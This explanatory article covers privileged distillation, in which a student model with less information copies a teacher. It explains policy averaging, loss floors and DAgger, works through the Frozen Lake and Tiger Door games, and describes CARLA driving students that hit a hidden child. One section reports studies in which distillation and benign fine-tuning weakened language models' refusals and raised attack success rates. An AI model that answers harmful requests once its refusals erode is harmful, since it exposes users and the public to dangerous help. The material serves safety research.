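# Safety properties lost when a privileged teacher is distilled into a deployable student

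## How a teacher with extra information trains a student

Privileged distillation trains a model, the student, to copy the behaviour of a teacher, a model or program that has information the student will lack when deployed. For example, a teacher that must cross a frozen lake may be given the position of the weak ice, so it goes straight across and steps around the weak patches. A student that receives only a picture, in which all the ice looks the same, learns to cross but cannot avoid the weak patches.

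Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021) built this case as a small simulated grid in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, and their student did walk out onto the ice. The teacher's route was the best one for anyone who knew where the ice was weak. It was safe only with that knowledge, and copying the teacher's actions did not give it to the student.

Privileged information is whatever the teacher can use in training that the student cannot observe once deployed. The term comes from a theory that Vapnik and Vashist published in 2009. In their scheme, as Robert and Qader (2026) explain in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, the extra information only helped to identify difficult training examples and was never used in the final decision. In distillation, however, the teacher uses the information to choose its actions, and the student learns to copy them.

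A student can lose several kinds of safety property in this way. A car or robot may break a constraint, which is a limit on its behaviour, such as avoiding collisions or staying within a maximum torque at a joint. A language model may answer a harmful request that its teacher refused. Any of these students may also drop a precaution, such as slowing down in fog or asking a question before acting.

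Closed-loop tests, in which the student's own actions determine what it meets next, are the informative way to measure whether it respects constraints. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) uses the main score of the driving simulator CARLA, which multiplies the share of the route completed by an infraction score that starts at 1.0 and shrinks with every violation. A student can therefore raise its score by driving further or by driving more safely, so the separate infraction counts are a better measure of safety. Refusals are usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. Precautions are harder to measure because leaving one out often causes no accident during the test.

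### The two stages

Developers use privileged teachers because reinforcement learning directly from observations is slow. A model that learns to drive from camera images by trial and reward must learn to interpret the images and choose actions at the same time, often from infrequent rewards. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as separating "learning to see" from "learning to act". Simulators make this possible because they hold the true state of the simulated world and can also produce the images a camera there would record. The paper points to controlled experiments in which distillation converged faster and more stably than reinforcement learning from observations alone, and to successes in driving, robotics and language models.

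*Learning by Cheating* (Chen et al., 2019) gave this method its popular name. In the paper, one agent learned to drive with access to the true street layout and the position of every road user, then taught a second agent that had only vision.

In the first stage, the developer obtains a teacher without considering what the student will be able to observe. The developer can train the teacher by reinforcement learning on a compact list of numbers that describes the whole situation, or write it by hand. PDM-Lite, the rule-based CARLA driver that Nguyen and colleagues started from, searches the lane map for a route, forecasts collisions from the exact outlines and motions of the vehicles around it, and brakes when it predicts one. Nguyen and colleagues observe that developers have mostly tuned such teachers to raise the teachers' own scores, expecting a stronger teacher to produce a stronger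 student.

The second stage trains the student to imitate the teacher under partial observability. A policy, the rule a model uses to turn inputs into actions, is fully observing if it receives the state, a complete description of the situation. It is partially observing if it receives only observations that depend on the state but don't fully determine it. A single image, for example, doesn't show velocities or anything hidden behind a parked van. Developers often compensate by giving the student a few recent observations; Song and colleagues use the last three. An ideal student could use its history to compute a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world.

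The student can in principle do whatever the teacher does if the history determines the state. Otherwise, the best policy under full observation may differ from the best policy under partial observation, even though the world and the rewards are identical. Histories that don't determine the state are common enough to matter. When Song and colleagues tried to predict the full state from observations in three simulated walking and running tasks, errors persisted, especially early in each run. They add that these errors could also come from an imperfectly trained predictor.

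#### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

The simplest way to train the student is behaviour cloning. The developer runs the teacher, records its action in each situation, and trains the student to predict that action from the observations the student would have had. The method's weakness is that all the training situations come from the teacher's runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a student that errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher meets. Over n steps, it can make on the order of n²ε mistakes, because one error may lead to a situation unlike any in the recordings, where more errors are likely. With ε at 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one error did not make others more likely.

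Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the teacher label the situations that the student reaches:

1. Run the teacher, record its actions, and train a first student on them.
2. Let the student act, if desired with the teacher taking over part of the time, and record the situations that arise.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
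4. Train a new student on everything gathered so far, and repeat.

The bound then becomes roughly unε, where ε now measures disagreement in the student's own situations. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and errors grow only in proportion to time. Otherwise, u may grow with n, which removes the advantage over cloning. Many safety failures are unrecoverable. For example, the teacher's advice is of little use once the walker has gone through the ice.

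DAgger's second limit, which matters more for privileged teachers, is that its guarantee is relative to the error of the best policy the student could adopt. If the student's observations do not reveal why the teacher turned left, even that policy will mispredict some of the turns, and further rounds of labelling will not reduce that error.

#### The KL imitation loss

Both methods need a measure of disagreement. For a teacher that assigns probabilities to actions, the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Warrington and colleagues write the loss in a form equivalent to the average, over the situations visited, of

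KL(π_T ‖ π_S) = Σ_a π_T(a | s) · log [ π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | o) ]

where π_T is the teacher, π_S the student, s the full state and o the student's observations so far. The sum runs over the possible actions, and it is zero only when teacher and student assign the same probabilities. In ordinary imitation both policies would have the same input. Here the teacher's probabilities depend on s and the student's on o, and the trouble with privileged teachers starts from that mismatch. For continuous outputs such as joint commands, developers often use the squared difference between the two actions instead; Song and colleagues do so.

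The formula above is the forward KL, which penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher is likely to do. The reverse KL swaps the two policies. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOPD* that this concentrates the student on the actions the teacher strongly favours and may discard less frequent alternatives. These could include a cautious action that the teacher takes only some of the time.

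Neither version includes the constraint itself, so safety affects training only through the teacher's actions. If the student is less likely to brake than its teacher, its loss is the same on an empty road as in front of a pedestrian, provided that each one's probability of braking is the same in both situations.

### Copying a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the same formulas apply. The situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. A developer's access to the teacher determines what they can copy. Output-based distillation uses only the teacher's finished text, which the student learns to predict token by token. This amounts to behaviour cloning, and it is the only option when the developer reaches the teacher through a commercial interface that returns nothing but that text, the case that *SODA*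 (2026) addresses.

In probability-based distillation, the student minimises the KL divergence at every position, which requires the teacher's probability for each candidate token. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, stress that these probabilities cover the tokens the teacher did not choose as well as the one it did. When the teacher refuses a request, its probabilities therefore show how close it came to answering, which the student could not learn from the text of that single refusal.

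In on-policy distillation, the counterpart of DAgger, the student writes and the teacher scores or corrects the text. Song and Zheng trace the idea to Ross and colleagues. They also report that in mathematical reasoning, a fixed teacher becomes worse at completing a solution correctly as the student's part grows longer, a difficulty that recalls the factor u.

In much of this work, the teacher is a larger model with the same prompt as the student, so it has no privileged information. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement information-symmetric in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*. Self-distillation is information-asymmetric because the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher's prompt contains the extra information.

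Robert and Qader describe the procedure for mathematics. The student writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens. The teacher then receives the problem, a reference solution and the student's attempt. At every position, it assigns a probability to each of about 150,000 possible tokens, without generating any text itself. Training raises the student's probability for tokens that the teacher gives more weight and lowers it for the others. At the start of training, any advantage the teacher has over the student comes from its prompt.

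### What the teacher has and the student lacks

| Privileged information | Example | What the student has in use | Behaviour that may rest on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects | A pedestrian outside the camera's view | Camera and other sensor readings | Braking in time |
| Noise-free measurements | Exact speed and acceleration of other cars | Estimates with errors | Crossing traffic with a narrow but sufficient gap |
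| Physical parameters | Ground friction, weight of a load | Recent movements and joint readings | Staying upright and within torque limits |
| A safety policy | Written rules in the teacher's prompt | The user's request | Refusing, or answering with care |
| A solution or reasoning trace | A worked answer, or feedback on a failed attempt | The problem alone | Checking and expressing doubt |

The rows differ in how much the student can recover. Robert and Qader take from robotics the criterion that privileged information is harmless if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. For example, a robot may be able to infer that the ground is slippery from how its feet have just moved. RMA, a robotics method, trains the student to regenerate the privileged information from its own history.

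Robert and Qader rank types of privileged information for language models by how much each presupposes the solution. A bare final answer is the riskiest and error feedback the safest, with plans and marking criteria in between. They say the literature only partly supports this ranking. They study mathematical reasoning, so by "safe" they mean harmless to the student's ability, not that the student will refuse dangerous requests.

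### Three causes of loss

A student may be less safe than its teacher because it lacked the teacher's extra information, because it had the information but copied the teacher badly, or because training damaged safe behaviour it had already learned, whatever the teacher knew. These causes need different remedies, and a single before-and-after score does not distinguish between them.

When the teacher uses information that the student lacks, the distillation loss has a minimum that no update to the student can lower. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives this minimum as the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action and the privileged input, which is how much the action reveals about the input beyond what the student's observations already reveal. The minimum is zero when the teacher uses nothing that the student lacks, as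 *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) makes explicit for ordinary on-policy distillation. Lowering the minimum therefore requires changing what the teacher uses or what the student can find out.

Yu and colleagues separate this floor from an ordinary difference in ability by giving the privileged information to both teacher and student and measuring how far their probabilities still differ at each token. The remaining difference cannot come from unequal information. To check the measure, they left the 20% of tokens with the largest remaining difference out of training, and the improvement after 100 steps fell to about half. Leaving out the 20% with the smallest difference changed little. These experiments tested ability, but the same comparison could show whether a student fails to refuse because it lacks the policy or because it cannot apply one.

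**Limited capacity or imperfect fitting** can leave a gap between student and teacher even when both have the same inputs. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to copy teachers of identical architecture, so the students had the capacity to match them. On handwritten digits, with enough examples, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of colour photographs, agreement was much lower, even after the researchers enlarged the training data. They identify optimisation as a key reason, since the students did not fully match their teachers even on the training images.

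A student smaller than its teacher can also lack the capacity to match it. Song and Zheng describe scaling experiments in which, at a fixed student size and training budget, a stronger teacher eventually produced a worse student. More data, longer training or a larger student may narrow this kind of gap, but they would not give the student information that only the teacher has.

**Erosion of earlier safety training** can occur without a privileged teacher. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) reported that further training on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a chat model's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect most clearly, using 138 versions of eight chat models further trained on five harmless datasets. In 84 of these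 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on one of the datasets, Alpaca, is a form of output-based distillation because another language model wrote its answers. But people wrote the answers in Dolly, another of the datasets, and training on it weakened refusals in 18 of 21 runs in the main experiment.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the further-trained versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds of request as well as before in all 138 further-trained versions. At the last position before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation. A probe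 shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it. Still, the result suggests that missing information did not weaken the refusals, because the distinction was still present in the models but no longer led to refusal.

The same erosion can occur during distillation. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used a KL loss to distil larger chat models into smaller ones on harmless instructions. The teacher had no privileged information, yet attack success rose on most of their safety benchmarks. A study that puts a safety policy in the teacher's prompt and then finds weaker refusals in the student therefore needs a control in which the same teacher, without the policy, trains the same student on the same prompts. If refusals weaken as much in the control, the hidden policy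 does not explain the weakening.

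## Why imitation averages out what the student cannot see

A student that lacks its teacher's information has to respond in the same way to situations it cannot tell apart, even when the teacher acts differently in them. The response that minimises the imitation loss is the average of the teacher's actions in those situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs in training. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call this result policy averaging in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. Warrington and colleagues proved an equivalent theorem at about the same time.

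Suppose a teacher model receives questions about drug doses, with a note in its prompt recording whether the user is a clinician. It answers clinicians and refuses everyone else. The student receives only the question, which gives no clue about who is asking. If clinicians sent 70% of the training questions, the student that best imitates the teacher answers 70% of the time, whoever the user is. It therefore answers 70% of the people the teacher would have refused and refuses 30% of the clinicians.

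The imitation gap is the difference between the teacher and this perfect imitator. It remains even after perfect training, because the student has already reached the lowest possible loss.

### Deriving the average

Take a single observation o. Several states s may be compatible with it, and each occurs in training with some probability P(s | o). The student's average KL loss at this observation is

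L(o) = Σ_s P(s | o) · Σ_a π_T(a | s) · log [ π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | o) ]

Now define the teacher's average policy at o:

π_avg(a | o) = Σ_s P(s | o) · π_T(a | s)

Multiplying and dividing by π_avg inside the logarithm splits the loss into two parts:

L(o) = Σ_s P(s | o) · KL(π_T(· | s) ‖ π_avg(· | o)) + KL(π_avg(· | o) ‖ π_S(· | o))

Only the second part of the loss depends on the student. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the student minimises the loss by matching π_avg exactly. The proof assumes that the student can represent any policy that depends only on its observations.

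If the teacher gives an action zero probability in every state compatible with what the student observes, the average also gives it zero probability. Imitation therefore can't produce a precaution that the teacher never needed, however valuable it would be to the student.

When the loss is the squared difference between continuous actions, the best student outputs the teacher's mean action, which the teacher might never take. For example, if a robot's teacher passes an obstacle on the left or the right depending on something the student cannot see, the mean of the two steering commands may steer the robot toward the obstacle.

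The reverse KL gives a normalised geometric mean, which favours the majority more strongly than the forward KL does. For example, suppose a teacher refuses with probability 0.99 in the 5% of cases that its hidden note marks as dangerous, and with probability 0.01 in the rest. The student refuses 5.9% of the time under the forward KL and 1.6% under the reverse KL.

No f-divergence, including the KL in either direction, avoids the problem. In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) construct a one-step decision with two states, two observations and two actions. They prove that, for every f-divergence, a student trained on unlimited data falls short of the best policy available to it by at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4, where the maximum reward is 1 and ε can be arbitrarily small. The number γ measures how well observations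 separate the states, from near 0 for almost useless observations to 1 for observations that reveal the state. At γ = 0.5, the shortfall is at least about 0.125.

#### The weights come from the training data

The probabilities P(s | o) describe the training situations, which may differ from those the student meets in deployment. A developer who doubles the share of dangerous cases in training changes the student's average without changing the teacher. In DAgger, these probabilities also shift as the student improves. Warrington and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and a sufficiently expressive student, repeated rounds still converge to such an average, weighted by the situations the final student reaches.

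When the student's input includes past actions, behaviour cloning trains it on the teacher's actions, which carry traces of the hidden information. In deployment, the past actions are the student's own and carry no such traces. Song and colleagues cite this "latching effect" as a reason cloning and DAgger-style training learn different policies from the same teacher. It could affect a cloned version of the dose model after its first few words. In the training data, only clinicians received answers that began helpfully, so if the model happened to begin helpfully, it would be more likely to continue.

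### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

When the student plays the average, the second part of the loss disappears and the first part remains. That remainder is the floor on the loss, the conditional mutual information between the teacher's action A and the hidden state S, given the observation:

I(A; S | O = o) = H(π_avg(· | o)) − Σ_s P(s | o) · H(π_T(· | s))

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves the same result for language models, with the hidden part of the prompt in place of the hidden state.

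Consider two equally likely states that look the same to the student. If the teacher always goes left in one and right in the other, the floor on the student's imitation loss is log 2, or about 0.69. For any teacher that never randomises, the floor at an observation is the entropy of the teacher's average policy there.

Mutual information can't be negative, so the average policy is at least as random as the teacher is on average. This randomness doesn't make the student cautious, as Weihs and colleagues show with a corridor whose goal lies at one end. The teacher walks straight to the goal, but the student can see only a short distance. The student's best policy is to pick a direction, walk until the end comes into view, and turn round if the goal isn't there. If the training situations are weighted evenly, as Weihs and colleagues assume, a perfect imitator instead goes left or right with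 equal probability at every step until it sees an end. When each end comes into view after nine steps, the imitator takes 81 steps on average to see one, while a student that keeps going the same way takes nine.

Language-model training shows signs of the same spreading. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from a copy of itself that had reference solutions to mathematics problems. The student's entropy rose to 0.70, and its agreement with the teacher on the most likely token fell from 93.2% to 88.8%. When the researchers trained mainly on attempts that had reached the correct answer, where the reference solution helped the teacher little, entropy reached only 0.49 and agreement stayed at about 93%. The difference fits the theory, but the paper also suggests that the loss function's cap on each token's contribution may have caused the drift.

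### When the gap is zero

The floor disappears if the hidden information never varies. Suppose the teacher's prompt contains the same safety policy in every training example. Each user request then has only one teacher distribution, so the average is that distribution and the student can match it exactly. The student can therefore learn what the teacher does under the policy without having the policy in its own prompt.

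If the rules vary between examples in ways the student cannot see, the student again has some error that training cannot remove. If a developer trains with a strict policy on half the examples and a permissive one on the other half, and nothing in the requests indicates which applies, the best student mixes strict and permissive behaviour. This matters when comparing experiments on language models, because a fixed rulebook and a hidden note about each user are both privileged information, but only the note creates a gap that training cannot remove.

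Even if the lowest achievable loss is zero, the student isn't guaranteed to behave safely, because the proof determines its policy only at observations that occur in training. For example, a rule against giving instructions for a particular poison has no effect on the loss if no training request relates to that poison.

The gap also disappears if the student can infer the hidden information from what it observes, but this can depend on the student's ability. *Overcoming Scaling Limits* points out that a mathematics problem determines its reference solution, so a sufficiently capable student could in principle work it out. In the strict mathematical sense, nothing is hidden, but a weaker student that can't solve the problem is in much the same position as one that lacks information.

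The paper's measurements suggest that this kind of gap shrinks as models grow. The researchers truncated failed attempts and had the model continue from there. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model reached the correct answer in 77% of continuations when given the reference solution and 37% without it. At 4 billion, the figures were 67% and 50%. A larger model can work out more of the solution from the problem alone, but a student of any size cannot detect weak ice from a picture that doesn't show it.

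The mutual information concerns only the teacher's actions, so a student can perfectly imitate a teacher that has a complete description of the world, as long as the teacher's choices depend only on what the student can see.

### Three games that imitation loses

Researchers have worked out how much reward the student loses by averaging in small games where they can calculate the best possible student. The table gives the average total reward in each game.

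| Game | Teacher | Imitating student | Best policy without the hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |
| Poisoned Doors, four doors | 2 | −0.67 in theory, −0.59 measured | 1 |

Frozen Lake is Warrington and colleagues' version of the ice crossing. The lake is a grid of 25 squares, with one patch of weak ice placed at random among the nine inner squares. The agent loses 2 points for each step, gains 20 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for stepping on the weak ice.

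The direct route takes four steps and earns 20 − 8 = 12 if the ice holds. The patch lies on that route in three of its nine possible positions. In those three cases, the teacher steps around it, which takes two more steps and earns 8. The teacher's average reward is therefore two-thirds of 12 plus one-third of 8, or 10.67, which matches the reported 10.66.

A student that goes straight across also earns 12 two-thirds of the time. In the other third, it falls through after two steps on average, for an average total of −104. Its expected reward is 8 − 34.67 = −26.67, again consistent with the reported figure. Walking around the lake takes eight steps and always earns 4.

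Let p be the probability that the patch lies on the direct route. Crossing is the better choice only if

12(1 − p) − 104p > 4

which requires p to be below 8/116, or about 7%. The actual risk is 33%. The imitator crosses anyway because this comparison plays no part in its training. In every position of the patch, the teacher's best route leads across the lake, and going straight is its most common action along the way. If falling through cost a million instead of 100, the teacher would still cross safely, so its actions and the student's training data would be unchanged. The student would walk out onto the ice just as before.

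The match with −26.67 implies that the trained student almost always took the most likely action. A student that drew its moves at random from the exact average would occasionally step sideways, because the teacher does so when the patch is directly ahead, but those sidesteps would not amount to a decision to go round the lake.

In Tiger Door, which Warrington and colleagues adapted from a much older problem, the student can press a button to get the information it lacks. The goal is in one of two places, a tiger is in the other, and the button reveals which is which. The teacher is given the goal's location, so it walks straight there in seven steps and earns 20 − 14 = 6. The imitator walks straight to one of the two places. Half the time it reaches the goal and earns 6, and half the time it meets the tiger and scores −14 − 100 = −114, so its average score is −54.

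Pressing the button takes extra steps that reduce the reward by 4, leaving 2. Pressing it would be worthwhile even if the chance of choosing the tiger were only one in 30. But the teacher never presses it on purpose, so averaging the teacher's actions gives the student no reason to press it, and more demonstrations from this teacher would not change that.

**Poisoned Doors**, from Weihs and colleagues, gives the student a safe option that the teacher ignores. The first door always pays 1, but opening it requires a code that never changes and that the student must learn by trial and error. One of the other doors pays 2, and the rest cost 2. The position of the good door changes in each round, and only the teacher has it. The teacher opens that door every time, so the imitator learns to pick at random among all the doors except the first. With N doors, its expected reward is

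−2(N − 3)/(N − 1)

For four doors this is −2/3. The result falls towards −2 as the number of doors grows, because a smaller share of them is good. The teacher still earns 2 each time.

Weihs and colleagues ran the four-door game with a ten-symbol code, trying ten settings for each method and keeping its best score. Training only by imitating a perfect teacher scored −0.59. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which had no teacher, did better, scoring 0. It failed to find the code but learned to avoid the dangerous doors.

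These games are extreme because their designers wanted imitation to fail. They show that a student can be dangerous even when its teacher and training are perfect, but they don't show how often this happens in realistic tasks.

### Identifiability and misleadingly small losses

Warrington and colleagues state a condition under which imitation avoids this problem. They call a teacher and student identifiable if the KL divergence between them, averaged over the situations the student reaches, is zero. The student then reproduces the teacher's actions everywhere it goes and earns the same reward. If every optimal teacher for a task has such a student, repeated imitation converges to the best policy available without the hidden information, provided the updates are exact and the student is sufficiently expressive. The researchers consider identifiability a strong condition that is unlikely to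 hold in practice.

A divergence close to zero gives no comparable guarantee. In a version of the lake where the ice directly ahead is weak one time in a thousand, the teacher would step aside only when it is weak. The perfect imitator would step aside 0.1% of the time, whether the ice is weak or not. Its loss at that square would be about 0.008, and smaller still when averaged with all the squares where teacher and student agree. Yet on weak ice the student would fall through 999 times in 1,000. The expected harm is roughly a thousandth of the harm from falling, which can be arbitrarily large without affecting the loss.

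A teacher might instead reach a fork with two equally safe paths and choose between them by a hidden coin toss. The student's loss floor there is 0.69, almost 90 times higher, yet the student is perfectly safe. The loss measures how much the teacher's actions depend on hidden information, not what happens when the student gets them wrong.

Average losses can also hide where the hidden information matters most. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, the hidden reference solution raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success by 40 percentage points when it continued failed attempts, but by only 4 points when it continued attempts that had ended correctly. The safety equivalent would be a student that matches its teacher closely in routine cases but departs from it in emergencies.

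#### Reading a plateau

If the imitation loss levels off well above zero, the student may lack information that the teacher has. Warrington and colleagues tracked the divergence between teacher and student in Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, over 20 runs each. In both games, it levelled off at a high value under ordinary imitation, while A2D, their method for adjusting the teacher to suit the student, eventually brought it close to zero.

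A plateau alone doesn't identify the cause, because a student that is too small or badly trained also stops improving. Warrington and colleagues ruled out both explanations by giving the same kind of student images that showed everything. That student converged to the teacher's solution, so the network and training method were adequate and the missing information explained the failure. Any developer with a simulator can run this test, since the simulator can draw the hidden objects into the student's view.

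The training loss of a language model is harder to interpret. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, the reference solution's content accounted for only 29.6% of the KL gap between the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and student. Another 55% came from a difference in formatting, the template that switches on the model's reasoning mode, and the rest came from the block and instructions surrounding the solution. The training loss also capped each candidate token's contribution, which removed more than 90% of the positive part of the divergence. A developer looking for a floor would need to calculate the uncapped divergence and give the teacher and student the same prompt format.

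### When observations nearly reveal the state

The successes of privileged distillation in driving and robotics show that averaging is often harmless. Song and colleagues explain why with a quantity they call decodability error. At step h, let b be the student's ideal belief about the state, given everything observed so far. Then

ε_h = average of [ 1 − the largest probability in b ]

This is the chance that the student's best guess about the state is wrong. It is zero when the history reveals the state.

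Consider a student that draws a state at random from its belief and does what the teacher would do there. Its action probabilities are exactly those of the averaging student. The drawn state differs from the true one only if at least one of them is not the most likely state, and each has probability ε_h of that. The student therefore acts on the wrong state with probability at most 2ε_h at each step. Adding up over an episode of H steps gives Song and colleagues' bound:

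J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2 · (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_H)

where J is the expected total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A student that computes its belief imperfectly incurs a further error term. With 100 steps and a decodability error of 0.001 at each, the student loses at most 0.2.

The same expression bounds how much the probability of any event, such as a collision or a broken torque limit, can differ between the teacher's runs and the student's. If the teacher never crashes, the student in this example crashes in at most 20% of episodes. For the bound to guarantee a crash rate below one in a million, the decodability error would have to average no more than five in a billion per step. The bound is a worst case and real students may do much better, but observations good enough for a high score may still be far from good enough to rule out rare accidents.

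In Frozen Lake, the student's best guess about the ice is initially wrong eight times out of nine. The bound exceeds 1 after a single step, so it correctly provides no guarantee.

#### How past observations help

Whether a longer history lowers the error depends on how predictably the world changes. Song and colleagues analyse a sensor that usually identifies the true state but, with a small probability δ, may report anything. If each action has a fixed result, each new reading tends to narrow the set of possible states, and errors become rare after the first few steps. A student that uses its whole history then loses an amount proportional to δ, however long the episode lasts.

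A student that receives only its last L readings has an additional loss of at most

2H · √S · (8δ)^(L/2)

where S is the number of states. With 100 states, 100 steps and 1% faulty readings, this term is below 0.01 for ten readings. For three readings it is about 45, which is no guarantee at all. The result applies to a close relative of DAgger with unlimited data.

Randomness in the world can remove this advantage. Song and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the state is drawn afresh at every step, so earlier readings give no information about the present state. The student's behaviour then departs from the teacher's by an amount that grows with δH up to a constant, no matter how much history the student has. Their experiments with noisy motors broadly support this, since reinforcement learning overtook distillation as the noise increased.

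Cai and colleagues give a stricter condition under which distillation provably works with a manageable amount of data and computation. The first observation must reveal the starting state, and the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine each later state. A student can then track the state without uncertainty. Each of the H steps in an episode carries a reward between 0 and 1. If the learned tracker makes a mistake in at most a fraction ε of the teacher's episodes, the student loses at most Hε in total reward. With mistakes in 1% of episodes, the student loses at most 1% of the largest possible total.

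A student can make large errors even when its teacher sees only slightly more than it does. Weihs and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional version of the corridor, with the goal in a random corner of a square. They trained students with a limited view to copy teachers that had the same view or a wider one, repeating each pairing 25 times. Students did nearly as well as possible when the views matched, but took much longer to reach the goal when the teacher's view was even slightly wider. The widest gaps were not always the worst. A teacher that sees a little further turns towards the goal a little earlier, when the student has no reason to prefer that direction.

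#### Predicting the action is enough

The decodability bound can be too pessimistic, because the student doesn't always need to identify the state. Song and colleagues therefore define an action-prediction error, which replaces the most likely state with the most likely teacher action:

ε_h(action) = average of [ 1 − the largest probability in π_avg ]

The bound still holds when the action-prediction error replaces the decodability error. If the teacher is deterministic, the action-prediction error is no larger than the decodability error and can be much smaller. For example, a student driving policy may be unable to tell whether the shape ahead is a dog or a fallen branch, but if the teacher brakes for both, this uncertainty does not add to the action-prediction error.

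The size of the gap therefore depends on the teacher as well as on the student's sensors. The student can learn to copy a teacher that slows at every blind corner, but not one that slows only when its privileged information shows a car behind the corner, even if both teachers drive equally safely.

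## Self-driving students that copy drivers who see everything

A careful human driver slows down beside a parked truck in case someone runs out from behind it. A simulated teacher that has the position of every pedestrian can slow down early when someone is there and otherwise pass at full speed. Warrington and colleagues built this situation in the CARLA simulator to find out how a student with only a camera would drive after copying such a teacher.

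### The child behind the truck

In each trial, the car approaches a parked truck. Half the time, a child runs into the road from behind it, at a speed that varies between trials. Warrington and colleagues wrote the teacher by hand and gave it the child's position and velocity. It slows down as it approaches the truck if there is a child, and otherwise drives at the speed limit. The student controls the steering, throttle and brake using greyscale images from a front camera. Until a child emerges, the images look the same whether or not one is behind the truck.

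The student, trained with a version of DAgger, learned quickly, but its final policy was to accelerate towards the truck and brake only once the child was visible, which was too late to stop reliably.

The researchers compared this student with four other models, training each kind ten times. They plotted the collision rates only as curves, so the table gives their description of each result instead of numbers. Because the child appears in half the trials, a car that hit every child would have a collision rate of 50%.

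| Training method | Input | Collisions with the child |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the hand-written teacher | Full state, including the child | Low |
| Reinforcement learning | Full state, including the child | Low |
| Imitating the hand-written teacher | Front camera | High |
| Reinforcement learning | Front camera | High |
| A2D, which adapts the teacher to the student | Front camera | Low |

The imitator with the full state and the one with only a camera copied the same behaviour, but only the one with the camera often hit the child. The collisions could be due to hidden information or to images being harder to interpret than a short list of numbers. The A2D result largely rules out the second explanation, because a student with the same camera learned to avoid the child when its teacher changed, so the images contained enough information for safe driving.

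#### How speed affects stopping distance

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not part of the experiment, shows why braking on sight can fail. A car travelling at speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, needs a distance of

v·t + v² / (2a)

to stop. With a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², that is about 28 m at 50 km/h and 13 m at 30 km/h. If a child steps out 20 m ahead, the slower car stops with almost 7 m to spare. The faster one travels 14 m before it begins to brake and reaches the child at about 37 km/h. A computer may react faster than one second, but braking alone still takes 14 m from 50 km/h, compared with 5 m from 30 km/h.

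Solving the same equation for speed gives the fastest a car can go and still stop within the distance d that it can see to be clear:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t

This limit is about 40 km/h for 20 m and 24 km/h for 10 m. The teacher never has to respect it, because the truck doesn't hide anything from the teacher.

Policy averaging doesn't produce the right speed either. Suppose the teacher passes the truck at 50 km/h when nobody is there and at 20 km/h when a child is. A student that minimises squared error would choose 35 km/h if a child were present in half the training trials, and 49.97 km/h if a child were present in one in a thousand. The student's speed therefore depends on how often children appear in the training data, when to be safe it should depend on how far the car can see.

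### Three asymmetries in full driving tasks

Warrington and colleagues designed their scenario to expose this failure. In *LEAD*, Nguyen and colleagues looked for similar failures in a student that already drove well by the standards of the field. This student, TFv5, predicts a path and a target speed from a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). Nguyen and colleagues identified three asymmetries between TFv5 and its rule-based teacher, PDM-Lite.

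**Visibility asymmetry** arises when the teacher reacts to something outside the student's sensor coverage. In an earlier draft, Nguyen and colleagues show PDM-Lite stopping for a fire truck that the student cannot yet see. The training data then contains the braking but not its cause, so the student has to associate the braking with something else in the image, which they call causal confusion. For example, it might learn to brake near a building that happened to be at that junction.

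**Uncertainty asymmetry** concerns things the student can see but cannot measure as precisely as the teacher. A car 60 m away and approaching at 15 m/s will arrive in four seconds. If crossing its path takes 3.8 seconds, a teacher with the exact speed can go. If the student's speed estimate may be wrong by 15%, the car could arrive at any time from about 3.5 to 4.7 seconds, so the student might not clear the path in time. On the project's website, Nguyen and colleagues describe a student that copied a teacher with very small safety margins, braked too late and hit a pedestrian in clear conditions.

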